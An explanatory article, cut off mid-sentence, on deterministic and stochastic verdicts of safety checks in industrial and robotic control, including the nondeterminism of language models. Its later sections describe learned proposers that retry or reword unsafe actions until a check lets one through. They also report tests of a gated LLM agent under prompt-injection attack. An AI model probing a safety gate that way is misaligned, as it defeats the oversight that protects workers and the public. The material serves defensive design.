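# Deterministic and stochastic safety verdicts in safety-critical control

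## How an automatic safety check decides

Safety-critical control is the automatic operation of equipment that can injure or kill people when it goes wrong, such as chemical reactors, railway signals, radiotherapy machines and factory robots. Such equipment usually has a dedicated component, the safety check, that examines the system's current state or a proposed action. It can block the action or force the system into a harmless state. The check's output is called a verdict. Most checks have two possible verdicts, allow and block, and some have a third, unknown.

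A deterministic verdict depends only on the check's declared inputs, software version and settings, so repeating the check with all three unchanged always gives the same verdict. A stochastic verdict can differ between runs even when all three are the same. Industrial trips and interlocks have traditionally given deterministic verdicts, even though the conditions they guard against involve chance, such as sensor noise, wear and people walking where nobody expected them. Engineers therefore have to decide where to use probability in a safety system, and whether it should affect the verdict itself. This old question has become urgent now that learned models propose control actions in working plants.

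### The loop

The proposer is whatever suggests the next action: a controller, an optimiser, a learned model or a person at a control desk. The proposed action goes to the safety check before it reaches the actuator, which is the valve, brake or motor that moves the physical equipment. If the check allows the action, the actuator carries it out. If the check blocks it, the actuator either stays as it is or drives the system to a safe state, such as stopped or shut down, which the system can reach and hold without harm. Sensors measure the result and the loop begins again.

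In an example with invented figures, a pressure vessel in a chemical plant becomes dangerous at 12 bar, and an ordinary controller keeps it near 8 bar by adjusting a feed valve. A second pressure transmitter sends its reading to a separate logic unit, which compares it with a set point of 10 bar. When the reading passes 10 bar, the unit cuts the current to a shut-off valve and a spring closes it. The 2 bar between the set point and the dangerous pressure is the margin.

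*Control systems*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), calls a device like this a trip, which detects that the plant has passed a set point and returns it to a safe state in time. An interlock prevents an operator or a control system from taking an action that might start a hazard. Both are safety checks. HSE advises against letting trips reset themselves without good justification, whereas an interlock releases once the condition clears. HSE also recommends actuators that move to the tripped position when they lose signal or power, which is the reason for the spring. It notes that actuators are often the least reliable part of a trip; if the valve sticks, the trip fails even when its verdict is correct.

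The second transmitter keeps a fault in the controller's transmitter from also disabling the trip. Suppose the controller's transmitter jams at 8 bar while the real pressure climbs. The controller goes on feeding the vessel, and a trip that used the same transmitter would also receive 8 bar and allow it. For this reason, HSE asks for protective systems that are sufficiently independent of the control system. The same problem exists in robotics. According to *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of robots that plan with learned models of their surroundings, a safety check that shares the planner's corrupted camera stream or map can reproduce the planner's failure.

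Roboticists usually call the check a safety filter. *Physical AI* (2026), another survey, divides it into a monitor, which evaluates each proposed command, and an intervention, which replaces the unsafe ones. Some filters alter the command as little as possible, while others hand control to a verified backup controller. Either way, the design must include a way to reach the safe state. A vessel with its feed shut off may still need emergency cooling, and a robot moving at full speed needs to be braked, because withholding its next command won't stop it.

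### Errors in the verdict and faults behind them

A safety check can make two kinds of error. A missed hazard is an unsafe action or state that the check allows, as when the vessel reaches 12 bar with the feed valve open. A false trip is a safe action or state that the check blocks, as when a loose wire causes the valve to shut at 7 bar. Moving the set point makes one error less common and the other more common. At 9 bar, the trip would catch fast pressure rises that a 10 bar setting misses, but it would also shut the plant down more often for harmless fluctuations.

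The causes of these errors also fall into two groups, which need different remedies. The ILO Encyclopaedia, the International Labour Organization's reference work on occupational health and safety, distinguishes random hardware failures from systematic faults. Random hardware failures have physical causes such as wear and occur at unpredictable times. Systematic faults come from errors in specification or design and appear under particular combinations of inputs or conditions. A corroded transmitter is a random hardware failure, and three transmitters with a two-out-of-three vote protect well against it. The vote does not help if the set point is 10 bar and the reaction is so fast that the pressure passes 12 bar before the valve can close. That set point is a design fault, and all three transmitters will measure 10 bar correctly but too late.

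Design faults account for a large share of recorded control system failures. HSE's booklet *Out of Control* analysed 34 incidents in which control systems failed, including fatal crushings, amputations and a malfunctioning radiation shield. The trade outlet FMLink described the second edition in *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* (2004). Inadequate specification was the main cause in 44 per cent of the incidents, and about three-fifths of the failures were in the system before it began operating. The sample is small and includes only incidents that came to one regulator's notice, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. Still, a check that does what its specification demands can be dangerous if the specification is wrong, so a repeatable verdict does not guarantee safety.

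Engineering standards specify separately what a safety system must do and how reliably it must do it. The main general standard for electronic safety systems is IEC 61508, published by the International Electrotechnical Commission. A basic guide to it (IEC, 2004) gives the example of a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover. The safety function is that when someone lifts the cover by 5 mm or more, the motor loses power and a brake stops the blade within one second. The safety integrity requirement is how likely the equipment must be to do this when needed, graded in four safety integrity levels (SILs) from SIL 1 (lowest) to SIL 4 (highest). The blade guard needs SIL 2. For a function needed no more than once a year, SIL 2 means an average chance of failure between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 each time, and each higher level cuts that chance by a factor of ten. Software does not wear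 out, so for software the level mainly determines the required development methods.

The 5 mm rule is deterministic, but the switch, circuit, motor and brake that carry it out each have some probability of failing.

### A robot and three designs for its check

A mobile robot makes the choice of verdict easier to see than a valve does. It travels towards an obstacle at 2 m/s. Its reaction time, which covers sensing, computing and the delay before the brakes bite, is 0.2 s, and it then slows at 2 m/s². The distance it needs to stop is the distance covered during the reaction time plus the braking distance:

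$$d = v\,t_r + \frac{v^2}{2a} = 2 \times 0.2 + \frac{2^2}{2 \times 2} = 0.4 + 1.0 = 1.4 \text{ m}$$

The safety check allows motion only if the measured gap exceeds 1.4 m plus a margin, and otherwise applies the brakes. The margin allows for errors in the measurement and in the assumed figures, and engineers usually use probability to set it. With a margin of 0.2 m, for example, the check allows motion only above 1.6 m. If the true gap is 1.3 m but the laser scanner measures 1.7 m, the check misses a hazard, because the robot can no longer stop in time. If the true gap is 1.5 m and the scanner measures it correctly, the check blocks the robot even though it could have stopped in time. The margin causes this false trip even when nothing is faulty.

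The obstacle in this example stands still throughout, to keep the arithmetic short, but real rules for robots near people add more terms. *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance between a Human and a Robot* gives the usual formula, in which the protective distance is the sum of the person's movement, the robot's travel during its reaction time, its stopping distance, an allowance for a reaching arm, and the uncertainty in both positions. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods* (Bricher and Müller, 2025), a study of robots that share a workspace with people, reports that where no sensor measures the person's speed, the relevant specification assumes 1.6 m/s at distances above half a metre. The robot in the example takes 1.2 s to react and stop, and a person walking towards it at 1.6 m/s covers 1.92 m in that time, so the required gap grows from 1.4 m to about 3.3 m before any margin.

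Engineers could build the check for this robot in at least three ways.

**Design A** applies a fixed rule to measured quantities. It compares the measured gap with 1.6 m and allows or blocks the action. Anyone can work out the verdict by hand from the reading.

**Design B** applies a fixed threshold to a risk score, an estimate of how likely harm is. A model estimates the probability of collision from the gap, the speed, the state of the floor and perhaps the lighting, and the check blocks motion when the estimate exceeds, say, 1 in 100,000. Although the score is a probability, design B is deterministic. Provided the computer's arithmetic repeats exactly, the same inputs always produce the same score and therefore the same verdict. Similarly, a person who takes an umbrella whenever the forecast chance of rain exceeds 30 per cent is applying a fixed rule to an uncertain forecast.

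**Design C** can give different verdicts on identical inputs. Suppose the check simulates 100 possible futures, drawing fresh random numbers each time for brake performance and sensor error, and blocks motion if any of them ends in a collision. If 1 per cent of possible futures end in a collision, the chance that none of the 100 simulations does is 0.99¹⁰⁰, so the check allows motion about 37 per cent of the time and blocks it otherwise, even with the same gap, speed and floor. A language model that samples its words at random and returns "safe" or "unsafe" can also vary in this way.

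Design A's verdict will also vary if the scanner reading flickers between 1.59 and 1.61 m, because the input changes. In design C, the verdict can change even when every declared input stays the same, so an engineer who reruns the check on recorded readings may not get the original verdict.

Working systems mix these features. In *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026), the check predicts the state that would follow from a proposed action, and a trained neural network assigns that state a number. If the number is zero or less, the action goes ahead; if it is above zero, a backup controller acts instead. The number is a certificate value, not a probability, but the check still follows design B, with a learned score, a fixed cut-off and no random draw. Bricher and Müller use learning earlier in the process. Their neural networks find a worker's body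 in camera images and estimate its distance, and a fixed rule based on the robot specification then sets the robot's permitted speed. In their experiments, this cut the time per work cycle by up to 15 per cent compared with conventional safety equipment. They state that the result is not a certified safety system, and one good reason for caution is that a repeatable rule does not make the distance estimate trustworthy.

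### Learned proposers and the 2025 guidance

For decades the proposer in a plant was a conventional controller or a trained operator whose behaviour was familiar, but that is changing. At Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, software agents trained by trial and error in a simulator now control the core of the unit that strips acid gases from natural gas, as Hydrocarbon Engineering reported in *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone*. The supplier, Yokogawa, connected the agents to the plant's existing control system so that its safety functions would still apply. In initial results, use of steam and of amine, the solvent that absorbs the gases, fell by 10 to 15 per cent, according to Control Global's *Aramco and Yokogawa commission autonomous-control, AI agents*, though the companies were still evaluating the project.

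Language models are moving into the same role, so far mostly in research. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes agents that continuously receive events from an automated production system and respond with control commands. Further training made the commands correct more often. In *From Detection to Action*, Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) used language models to plan recovery from equipment faults in a simulated mixing unit and a simulated chemical reactor. A deterministic stage then tests each plan against the plant's interlocks, its operating limits and a simulation of its physics before any command reaches an actuator. If no plan passes within a set time, a separate safety system takes over.

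This division of labour appeals to those who certify the plant because, if the safety argument rests on the check alone, engineers can retrain or replace the proposer without repeating the argument. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) examines when that holds. One condition is that the proposer can reach the actuator only through the check. Another concerns retries. Suppose a check wrongly allows an unsafe action 5 per cent of the time, and a proposer, such as a language model that generates another plan after each rejection, keeps submitting new unsafe actions until one passes. If the errors are independent, the chance that an unsafe action gets through is 1 − 0.95ⁿ after *n* attempts: 40 per cent after ten and 92 per cent after fifty. If the check would allow either all of the actions or none, retrying adds nothing. The check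 in the paper's example applies a fixed cut-off to noisy measurements, so a deterministic verdict does not by itself remove the problem.

On 3 December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the Australian Cyber Security Centre and seven other agencies from North America, Europe and New Zealand published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The agencies wrote that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, meaning the computers and devices that monitor or control physical processes.

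The agencies gave two reasons. AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions in industrial environments on its own, and it can fabricate plausible but false answers or data, which would mislead the people who act on them. The agencies do not list randomness as a reason, but they mention it in their definition of a language model, where they note that engineers usually build it in so that the same prompt does not always produce the same response. Both objections would still apply if an operator switched off the random sampling so that the model answered identically every time, because it could fabricate the same false reading on every run.

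The guidance is voluntary and allows considerable use of learned models outside the safety decision. The agencies note that some local controllers already run small pre-trained models for tasks such as spotting anomalies and maintaining a known safe state. For AI that acts directly on equipment, they advise keeping a person in the loop, logging inputs and outputs, and setting thresholds at which the plant falls back to conventional automation or manual control.

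## What "deterministic" means and what it does not

A language model may give two different answers to the same question even with random sampling switched off. The engineers who run the server can correctly call it deterministic while an operator using it correctly calls it nondeterministic, because they count different things as its input.

In *Determinism* (2021), the computer scientist Edward Lee treats determinism as a property of models, not of physical systems. A model here is a description, such as a set of equations, a circuit diagram or the text of a program. It is deterministic if it allows exactly one behaviour for given inputs. Whether it does depends on what the modeller counts as an input and on what an observer can see of the behaviour.

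The physical machine can always depart from its model, for example when heat damages a chip or a stray particle flips a bit in memory. In an earlier paper, *The Past, Present and Future of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2015), Lee explains why a deterministic model is still useful. When the model allows only one behaviour, any other behaviour is a fault, and a test can detect it. If the model allows many behaviours, a tester who sees an unfamiliar one cannot tell whether something has broken.

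Time is the input people most often forget. When data arrive while a program is running, the program's text fixes what it computes from each value but not how fast the computer runs the steps, so a value that arrives at a given moment may come just before or just after the program checks for it. If arrival times count as inputs, even a simple program may therefore behave in several ways on the same inputs.

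Some simultaneous events have no natural order. Lee gives the example of three billiard balls in a line, with the outer two striking the middle one at the same instant. If the masses differ, Newton's laws permit more than one outcome. A safety check that can receive two messages with the same timestamp has a similar problem, so its designers have to state a rule for which message comes first.

### Writing down the inputs

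On Lee's account, declaring a check's inputs is itself engineering work. The inputs for the pressure trip and the mobile robot would be roughly as follows.

The check's first inputs are the readings, meaning the numbers that reach it after any conversion and rounding. The actual pressure in the vessel is not an input, because the check has no access to it.

A safety verdict can depend on the age of a reading as well as its value. A robot moving at 2 m/s covers 0.6 m in 0.3 s, so a sensible check discards readings older than, say, 0.1 s. It will then allow motion on a fresh reading of 1.7 m but block it on a stale reading of the same distance. Message order matters too. If one message switches a motor on and another switches it off, the motor's final state depends on which one the controller handles last.

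Stored state is easy to overlook because it sits inside the check. A latching trip stays tripped until somebody resets it. At 9 bar, it keeps the feed valve shut if the pressure has already passed 10 bar, but leaves the valve open if the pressure has never reached 10 bar.

The software version covers more than the check's own code, because the compiler, the mathematical libraries and the type of processor can all change a computed number. Settings include the 10 bar set point, but also others that few operators have heard of. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, changed only a language-model engine's attention backend, the code that carries out one of the model's main calculations. The generated text changed on 39 to 55 per cent of prompts. Verma also cites a survey in which researchers swapped the whole engine but kept the model, prompts, precision and hardware the same. One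 model's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems varied by 16.6 percentage points across five engines.

An engineer could make almost any check deterministic on paper by declaring everything that might affect its verdict as an input, down to the temperature of the chip and the number of other people using the server. For the list to be useful, engineers must be able to record or control every entry, and every entry should have some proper bearing on safety. The age of a reading meets both requirements. The number of other customers on a shared server fails the second, since it has nothing to do with whether a valve should close.

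### Neighbouring properties

A check with a deterministic verdict can lack accuracy, steadiness, speed or clarity, though people often take "deterministic" to imply all four.

A deterministic system is not necessarily correct. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, define deterministic inference for language models and give the extreme example of an engine that meets the definition by returning zeros for every prompt. Such an engine is consistent but useless. A pressure trip mistakenly set to 100 bar instead of 10 is just as consistent.

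Determinism also does not mean that similar inputs get similar verdicts. The robot's fixed rule blocks motion at a reading of 1.600 m and allows it at 1.601 m, every time. Any rule with a threshold has such an edge. Engineers know where this one is, but a learned risk score may have others in places nobody has checked. With a random check, the probability of each verdict can change more gradually. The check that simulates 100 futures allows motion about 37 per cent of the time when 1 per cent of futures end in collision, and about 33 per cent of the time when 1.1 per cent do.

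A deterministic verdict can also arrive too late. Lee describes asynchronous circuits, which have no central clock. They always compute the same function, but the time they take can vary. Qin and colleagues likewise state that their definition does not require a request ever to finish. If a robot moves at 2 m/s, a correct, repeatable "block" that takes three seconds arrives after the robot has travelled 6 m. Real-time engineers therefore specify a worst-case response time and prove or measure it separately from determinism.

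Determinism is also independent of explainability. Anyone can check the 1.6 m rule by hand, whereas a neural network with fixed weights may return the same score for the same input every time without giving an engineer any reason to believe it. A stochastic procedure can also be easy to explain, such as a security gate that picks one visitor in ten at random for a search.

### Rounding, scheduling and late messages

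Most unwanted variation in software comes from choices that programmers left to the machine. The smallest of them is the order of an addition. Computers hold most fractions only approximately, and in double precision, the usual format, they keep about 16 significant digits and round after every step. Imagine a check that adds three leak rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 kg/s and shuts off the supply if the total is above 0.6 kg/s. The total depends on which pair the computer adds first:

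$$(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 = 0.6000000000000001$$

$$0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.6$$

In the upper line, 0.1 + 0.2 rounds to slightly more than 0.3, and the excess remains after the last addition. In the lower line, 0.2 + 0.3 comes to exactly 0.5. The trip therefore fires for one order but not the other, even though the readings are identical. The true total is not above 0.6, so this is a false trip.

Two computers running the same formula can disagree about the verdict because of a difference of 10⁻¹⁶ kg/s, which is too small to measure or to harm anyone. Adding the numbers in a fixed order prevents this. So does counting in whole grams per second, because computers add whole numbers exactly in any order, provided the total fits the number format. Longer sums can produce a wider variety of results. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), Thinking Machines Lab shuffled eight numbers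 10,000 times and added them up each time. The exact total was zero, but the computer gave 102 different answers, all tiny.

Parallel scheduling can cause much larger differences. *Achieving Determinism in Adaptive AUTOSAR* (Menard, Goens and colleagues, 2019) describes a small program written for the AUTOSAR Adaptive Platform, a standard software platform for vehicles. The program asks a server to set a variable, add to it and report the result, which a reader of the code would expect to be 3. By default, however, the platform gives each request its own thread, a separate strand of work, and the operating system decides which thread runs first, so the program could print any of four results.

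They then examined a more realistic case, the emergency brake assistant that the AUTOSAR consortium distributes as a demonstration. It is a chain of five components running on two computers. A camera component sends a video frame roughly every 50 ms, and the later components find the lane, detect vehicles in it and decide whether to brake. Each of these later components wakes every 50 ms and reads an input buffer that holds only one item, so a frame is lost if the next one arrives before the component has read it. The vehicle detector can also pair one frame with the lane markings from another.

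Menard and colleagues added code to count dropped and mismatched data and ran the application 20 times, with 100,000 frames in each run. The error rate averaged 5.60 per cent, but ranged from 0.018 per cent in the best run to 22.25 per cent in the worst. It seemed to depend mainly on how the components' wake-up times lined up, which depended on when each component had started. The application is a demonstration not intended for road use, so the figures don't measure braking errors in production cars. The variation is still a problem for testing because, unlike the output of a random number generator with known odds, it had no stable rate. An engineer who tested only the best run would have badly misjudged the next one.

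Their remedy was to timestamp every message and make each component process messages in timestamp order. A receiver waits for a fixed allowance to be sure that no earlier message is still on its way. The allowance covers the sender's computing time, the slowest expected delivery and any difference between clocks. With the allowances they chose, a brake signal can come up to 75 ms after the frame reaches the first processing component, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about a metre. With this change, the errors stopped on their test hardware. If a computation or message exceeds its allowance, the software can detect and report it instead of silently losing a frame.

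The platform's own remedy was a narrower one, a "deterministic client" that made individual components repeatable but did not control the messages between them. Haraldsson, Basu and colleagues (2026) note in *An Investigation of the AUTOSAR Adaptive Platform from an Industry Perspective* that later releases of the standard dropped the requirements for this client.

Time limits on solvers create the same kind of dependence less visibly. Many optimisers and planners improve their answer in rounds until time runs out. Suppose a check has 20 ms to find a safe braking path. It might complete 40 rounds on an idle computer and find one, but complete only 25 on a busy computer and find none. The verdict then changes with the computer's workload even though the readings are the same. Limiting the number of rounds removes this dependence, provided the slowest possible case still fits the time available.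 A time limit should remain as a backstop, with a fixed consequence when it expires.

### Language models at temperature zero

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It scores every possible next token and, in normal use, picks at random among the likely ones. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero the model always picks the highest-scoring token, so the same input should produce the same output every time.

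Thinking Machines Lab tested this by giving a large open model the same request, "Tell me about Richard Feynman", 1,000 times at temperature zero. The responses included 80 different texts. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other eight gave it as "New York City".

Batching caused the difference. A server processes requests from many users together, and the batch size determines how its graphics processor splits up long sums. Different splits produce different rounding, as in the leak example, and a change in the last digits can occasionally swap the two most likely tokens. The server gives the same output for the same complete set of requests, so its engineers can call it deterministic, but an individual user can't control which other requests are in the batch. When the researchers replaced the arithmetic routines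 with batch-invariant ones, whose rounding does not depend on batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical.

One changed token tends to change the tokens after it, because the model reads its own earlier output before choosing the next token. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time and then again on a busy server. The two outputs for a request typically matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first mismatch most pairs had almost nothing in common. A rounding error therefore has many more chances to affect the verdict when a model reasons at length before answering "allow" or "block" than when it answers in one word.

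The effect can change verdicts. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports a test of language models as judges of other models' answers. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut the rate at which GPT-4o-mini changed its verdict on repeated trials from 13.3 to 2.8 per cent, but GPT-4.1-mini's rate fell only from 13.9 to 7.9 per cent and was still 50 per cent on one of the 29 questions. The cause is probably how the provider's servers compute the answers, although researchers outside the company cannot confirm that.

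Measurements like these can also confuse variation in a model with variation in its judge. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that, at temperature zero, models refused between 5 and 12 per cent of harmful prompts on some runs but not on others. Some of this variation came from the judge, another language model that labelled the responses. One tested model gave five identical responses to each of 154 prompts, yet the judge gave mixed labels for nine of those prompts. The judge ran at its provider's default temperature, so its verdicts were still subject to random sampling.

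### What repeatability costs

The traditional way to make scheduling deterministic is a fixed timetable, in which every task runs in the same order and has its own reserved slot. Lee points out in his 2015 paper that this wastes processor time, because a task that handles rare events takes up its slot even when nothing is happening. Making timing repeatable wastes even more computing capacity. Builders of safety-critical systems switch off processor features that save time on average but unpredictably, forbid multitasking, and buy processors far faster than the work requires.

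They also freeze the hardware. A newer processor may execute the same flight-control program correctly but with different timing, and the manufacturer would then have to repeat an expensive certification. Lee reports that aircraft makers such as Boeing and Airbus therefore stockpile enough microprocessors for a whole production run, which may last 50 years. He thinks this is avoidable. His group at Berkeley built a processor with repeatable timing that did more total work than a comparable conventional one, as long as the program could keep four threads busy.

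A plant that pins its software versions also delays security fixes, and its engineers must repeat their tests after each update.

Making a language model's output deterministic slows it down, by an amount that has varied a great deal with the method and the workload. In Thinking Machines Lab's test, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 55 with batch-invariant routines, and 42 after some tuning. In the same month, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced a deterministic mode with an average slowdown of about 34 per cent. Gond and colleagues later measured that mode on batch jobs and found losses of 24 to 36 per cent. When just one request out of eleven needed repeatable output, the whole group had to use the slow routines, and the server's throughput fell by 56 per cent.

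Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CoRun*, measured losses of up to 74 per cent for batch-invariant inference in another widely used engine. Both groups also developed faster methods. Gond and colleagues let the server generate text in the ordinary, fast way, recompute short stretches under fixed conditions, and discard whatever does not match. With one demanding request out of eleven, the server stayed within 3 per cent of normal speed. Zhao and colleagues keep the fast routines and hold conditions constant by processing each prompt alone and then padding every group to the same size with dummy entries. This raised output by 15 to 324 per cent over batch-invariant inference, but it is wasteful when few users are active. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a large Chinese model, describes custom routines that make the overhead negligible during text generation.

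Some modes named "deterministic" are deterministic only under certain conditions. Qin and colleagues compared the raw scores that two popular engines produced for the same prompts as they varied the batch size, the way the engine divided long prompts, and its reuse of earlier results. Three of the four deterministic configurations repeated every score exactly on one model, but all four showed mismatches in every kind of test on another. Qin and colleagues' own engine, Vosti, matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models, and they have a machine-checked proof for much of its design. Vosti generated text 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as the batch-invariant modes of vLLM, one of the two engines, but was slower than both engines in their ordinary modes.

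These slowdowns affect servers with many users, where speed depends on grouping requests. A safety check that runs a small network on its own computer can process one request at a time and lose very little speed. A plant that sends its safety questions to a shared service would face the slowdown, but the delay there may rule out the idea anyway. On a server receiving 18 requests per second, Gond and colleagues found that the median reply took 2.84 seconds in the ordinary mode and 10.6 seconds in the older deterministic mode.

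### Three hard cases

Whether a neural network with fixed weights gives exactly the same output each time depends on the hardware, software and settings used to run it, as well as on its input. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) reports that repeated runs on ordinary inference software gave results identical to the last bit when the type of graphics processor, software versions, number format, division of work between processors and batch size all stayed the same. Results also matched across different physical cards of the same type. A program running on an ordinary processor could predict the rounding errors of several types of graphics processor.

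The exception was a routine for some compressed models, in which many cores add to one running total in whatever order they finish. Repeated runs with this routine diverged although Cankaya had changed nothing, and switching the same model to another routine removed the divergence. A network with fixed weights can therefore be used in a deterministic check, as long as engineers pin or record those conditions and avoid such routines. If the network's score is compared with a fixed threshold, as in design B, most rounding differences won't change the verdict, but they can still flip it when the score is very close to the threshold.

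A check with a stored random seed is deterministic only if the seed is a declared input. Computers usually produce "random" numbers by a fixed procedure that starts from a number called the seed, and the same seed gives the same sequence. If design C, the check that simulates 100 futures, draws a new seed for each decision and does not declare it, the verdict is stochastic. If the seed is declared, the same check is deterministic by definition. Storing the seed makes a decision repeatable, but two otherwise identical situations can still get opposite verdicts if their seeds differ.

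If several simulations run in parallel and draw from one shared random sequence, the results vary even with a fixed seed, because the scheduling determines which simulation gets which number. Zhao and colleagues avoid this in their language-model server by giving each request its own random sequence, so its position in the batch does not affect the numbers it draws.

People disagree most about whether a fixed rule with a noisy sensor is deterministic, and Lee's question about inputs settles it. Suppose the true gap in front of the robot is 1.62 m and the scanner's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.02 m. About 16 per cent of the readings will be at or below 1.60 m, so the check will block the robot on roughly one reading in six even though the true gap stays the same. The verdict is deterministic as a function of the reading but stochastic as a function of the true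 gap. Testing the software requires the deterministic description, while estimating how often the robot will stop unnecessarily requires the stochastic one.

Designers often reduce the flicker by using two thresholds, so that the check blocks the robot at 1.6 m and releases it only above 1.7 m. A reading of 1.65 m then gives "allow" if the robot was already moving freely and "block" if the check had already stopped it. The verdict is still deterministic, provided the check's stored state is listed as an input.

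## Whether chance should enter the verdict itself

A check that draws fresh random numbers for every decision will occasionally allow something it should block. The main objections to random verdicts arise because many safety checks decide thousands of times an hour, so an error rate that looks acceptable for one decision may be too high over many.

### A hazard that continues

Suppose the mobile robot stands facing an obstacle while a faulty planner keeps proposing to drive on. Its check is design C, which blocks the move if any of 100 randomly simulated futures ends in a collision. If 6.7 per cent of possible futures end in a collision, all 100 simulations miss the danger with probability 0.933¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 1,000. At ten decisions a second, the check runs 36,000 times an hour, so on average it wrongly allows the robot to move about 36 times an hour. The first wrong verdict has an even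 chance of coming within 70 seconds.

The harm from a wrong "allow" depends on what it starts. A feed valve that needs five seconds to open hardly moves in the tenth of a second before the next verdict closes it. Some mechanical presses cannot stop once a stroke has begun, so one wrong verdict can crush a hand.

A defender of random checks could reply that fixed rules also make repeated errors because sensors are noisy, but in the robot example the margin makes these errors harmless. The scanner has a standard deviation of 0.02 m, so at a true gap of 1.55 m about 1 reading in 160 exceeds the fixed 1.6 m threshold, and the deterministic check gives a wrong "allow" about every 16 seconds. The robot needs only 1.4 m to stop, and at that gap a reading above 1.6 m would take an error of ten standard deviations.

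Designers can shrink a random check's miss rate too. With 1,000 simulations instead of 100, the chance of missing the 6.7 per cent danger falls to about 1 in 10³⁰. But the larger check also blocks more often when the danger is small. If only 1 future in 1,000 ends in a collision, the larger check blocks 63 per cent of the time, compared with about 10 per cent for the smaller one. The exposure argument therefore does not rule out random checks, but it does mean that designers have to multiply the miss rate by the number of decisions before they call it small.

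### A request that comes back

Approving actions is harder, because the proposer can ask again. By Wan and colleagues' retry formula, a check that wrongly allows an unsafe request 1 per cent of the time, independently on each try, has a 63 per cent chance of allowing it at least once in 100 tries and a 95 per cent chance in 300. Wu, Chen and Liu (2022), in *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization*, give this as a reason to distrust random classifiers, since one that is 99 per cent accurate on every input will probably err within a few hundred attempts.

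Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, gives the formula for a mixture of safe and unsafe requests. If a fraction *q* of the requests is unsafe and the check misses each unsafe one with probability β, the chance of at least one miss in *H* requests is

$$R = 1 - (1 - q\beta)^H$$

If one request in ten is unsafe and the miss rate is 1 per cent, the risk of at least one miss over 100 requests is 9.5 per cent. If every request is unsafe, keeping that risk to 1 per cent requires a miss rate of about 1 in 10,000.

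A deterministic check gives an identical request the same verdict every time. In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) call a random check's weakness to repeated requests the "Nag Factor", a term from research on children who keep asking until a parent gives in. They compare two checks with the same average accuracy. If 100 different unsafe requests are each submitted 100 times, a deterministic check with a 1 per cent miss rate allows one of them every time and never allows the other 99. A random check with the same miss rate allows about 63 of them at least once.

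The protection covers only identical requests. A proposer that rewords its plan or changes the last decimal place of a quantity has submitted a new input, which a fixed check may wrongly approve.

Ray tested how blocking changes the behaviour of a proposer, in this case a language-model agent that carries out tasks with software tools while an attacker tries to divert it. Without a gate, 45 attacks succeeded over 949 episodes. A strict gate cut that to 4, but it blocked 78 per cent of the agent's calls, and the share of legitimate tasks completed fell from 25 to 18 per cent. A lighter gate blocked 12 per cent of calls. In a paired comparison of 389 tasks, it stopped 29 attacks that had succeeded without it, but 22 other attacks succeeded only with the gate. Ray takes these 22 as evidence that a refusal changes what the agent does next, although an agent that samples its words at random could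 produce some of them by chance.

Error rates measured on a fixed list of requests can therefore mislead. Ray proves this with two hypothetical systems. Their checks have the same error rates, and their proposers behave the same way when nothing blocks them. After a block, however, one system stops safely while the other proposes another violation. No amount of testing without the gate can distinguish them.

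One remedy is to give the check memory, so that it can, for example, count refusals and lock the proposer out after three. Ray solved a two-step model exactly, with a 5 per cent limit on the risk of an unsafe episode. The best rule that used the whole history had an average cost of 0.55, compared with 0.86 for the best rule that used only the current score and the time, and 1.14 for the best fixed threshold.

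*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes monitors that estimate the probability of an upcoming violation and issue a warning instead of blocking the action, so the proposer has no refusal to work around. One such monitor warned up to 15.84 seconds ahead in driving scenarios, without false alarms. The survey suggests reserving hard blocks for severe violations that are nearly certain, but it found no study that compared warnings with blocking on the same tasks.

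Another remedy keeps the random rule but fixes its draws. Cotter, Gupta and Narasimhan (2019) study ways to do this in *On Making Stochastic Classifiers Deterministic*. In the method that Wu and colleagues attribute to them, a hash, a fixed scrambling procedure, turns the input into a number that replaces the random draw. The same request then always gets the same verdict, and the overall approval rate stays close to the original. However, nearly identical requests can get unrelated draws, so a proposer can obtain a fresh one by changing a trivial detail. Wu and colleagues also analyse a simpler method, which draws one threshold at the start and applies it to every input. Similar requests then usually get the same verdict, but the overall approval rate can be further from the original.

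### When one block is enough

The strongest argument for chance applies to hazards that persist. Suppose a random check detects a certain fault only 1 per cent of the time. At ten runs a second, it has a 99.8 per cent chance of detecting the fault within a minute. A deterministic check that misses the fault will keep missing it as long as its inputs stay the same.

This helps if one block is enough, as it is for a trip that latches. Once such a trip has shut the feed valve, later wrong verdicts cannot reopen it. With a latch, the check that wrongly allows motion 36 times an hour would fail to block twice in a row only once in a million cases. HSE's advice against trips that reset themselves supports latching, and so does nuclear practice. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC, 1999) quotes an engineering standard that defines a protective function as including "the initiation and completion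 of the protective action".

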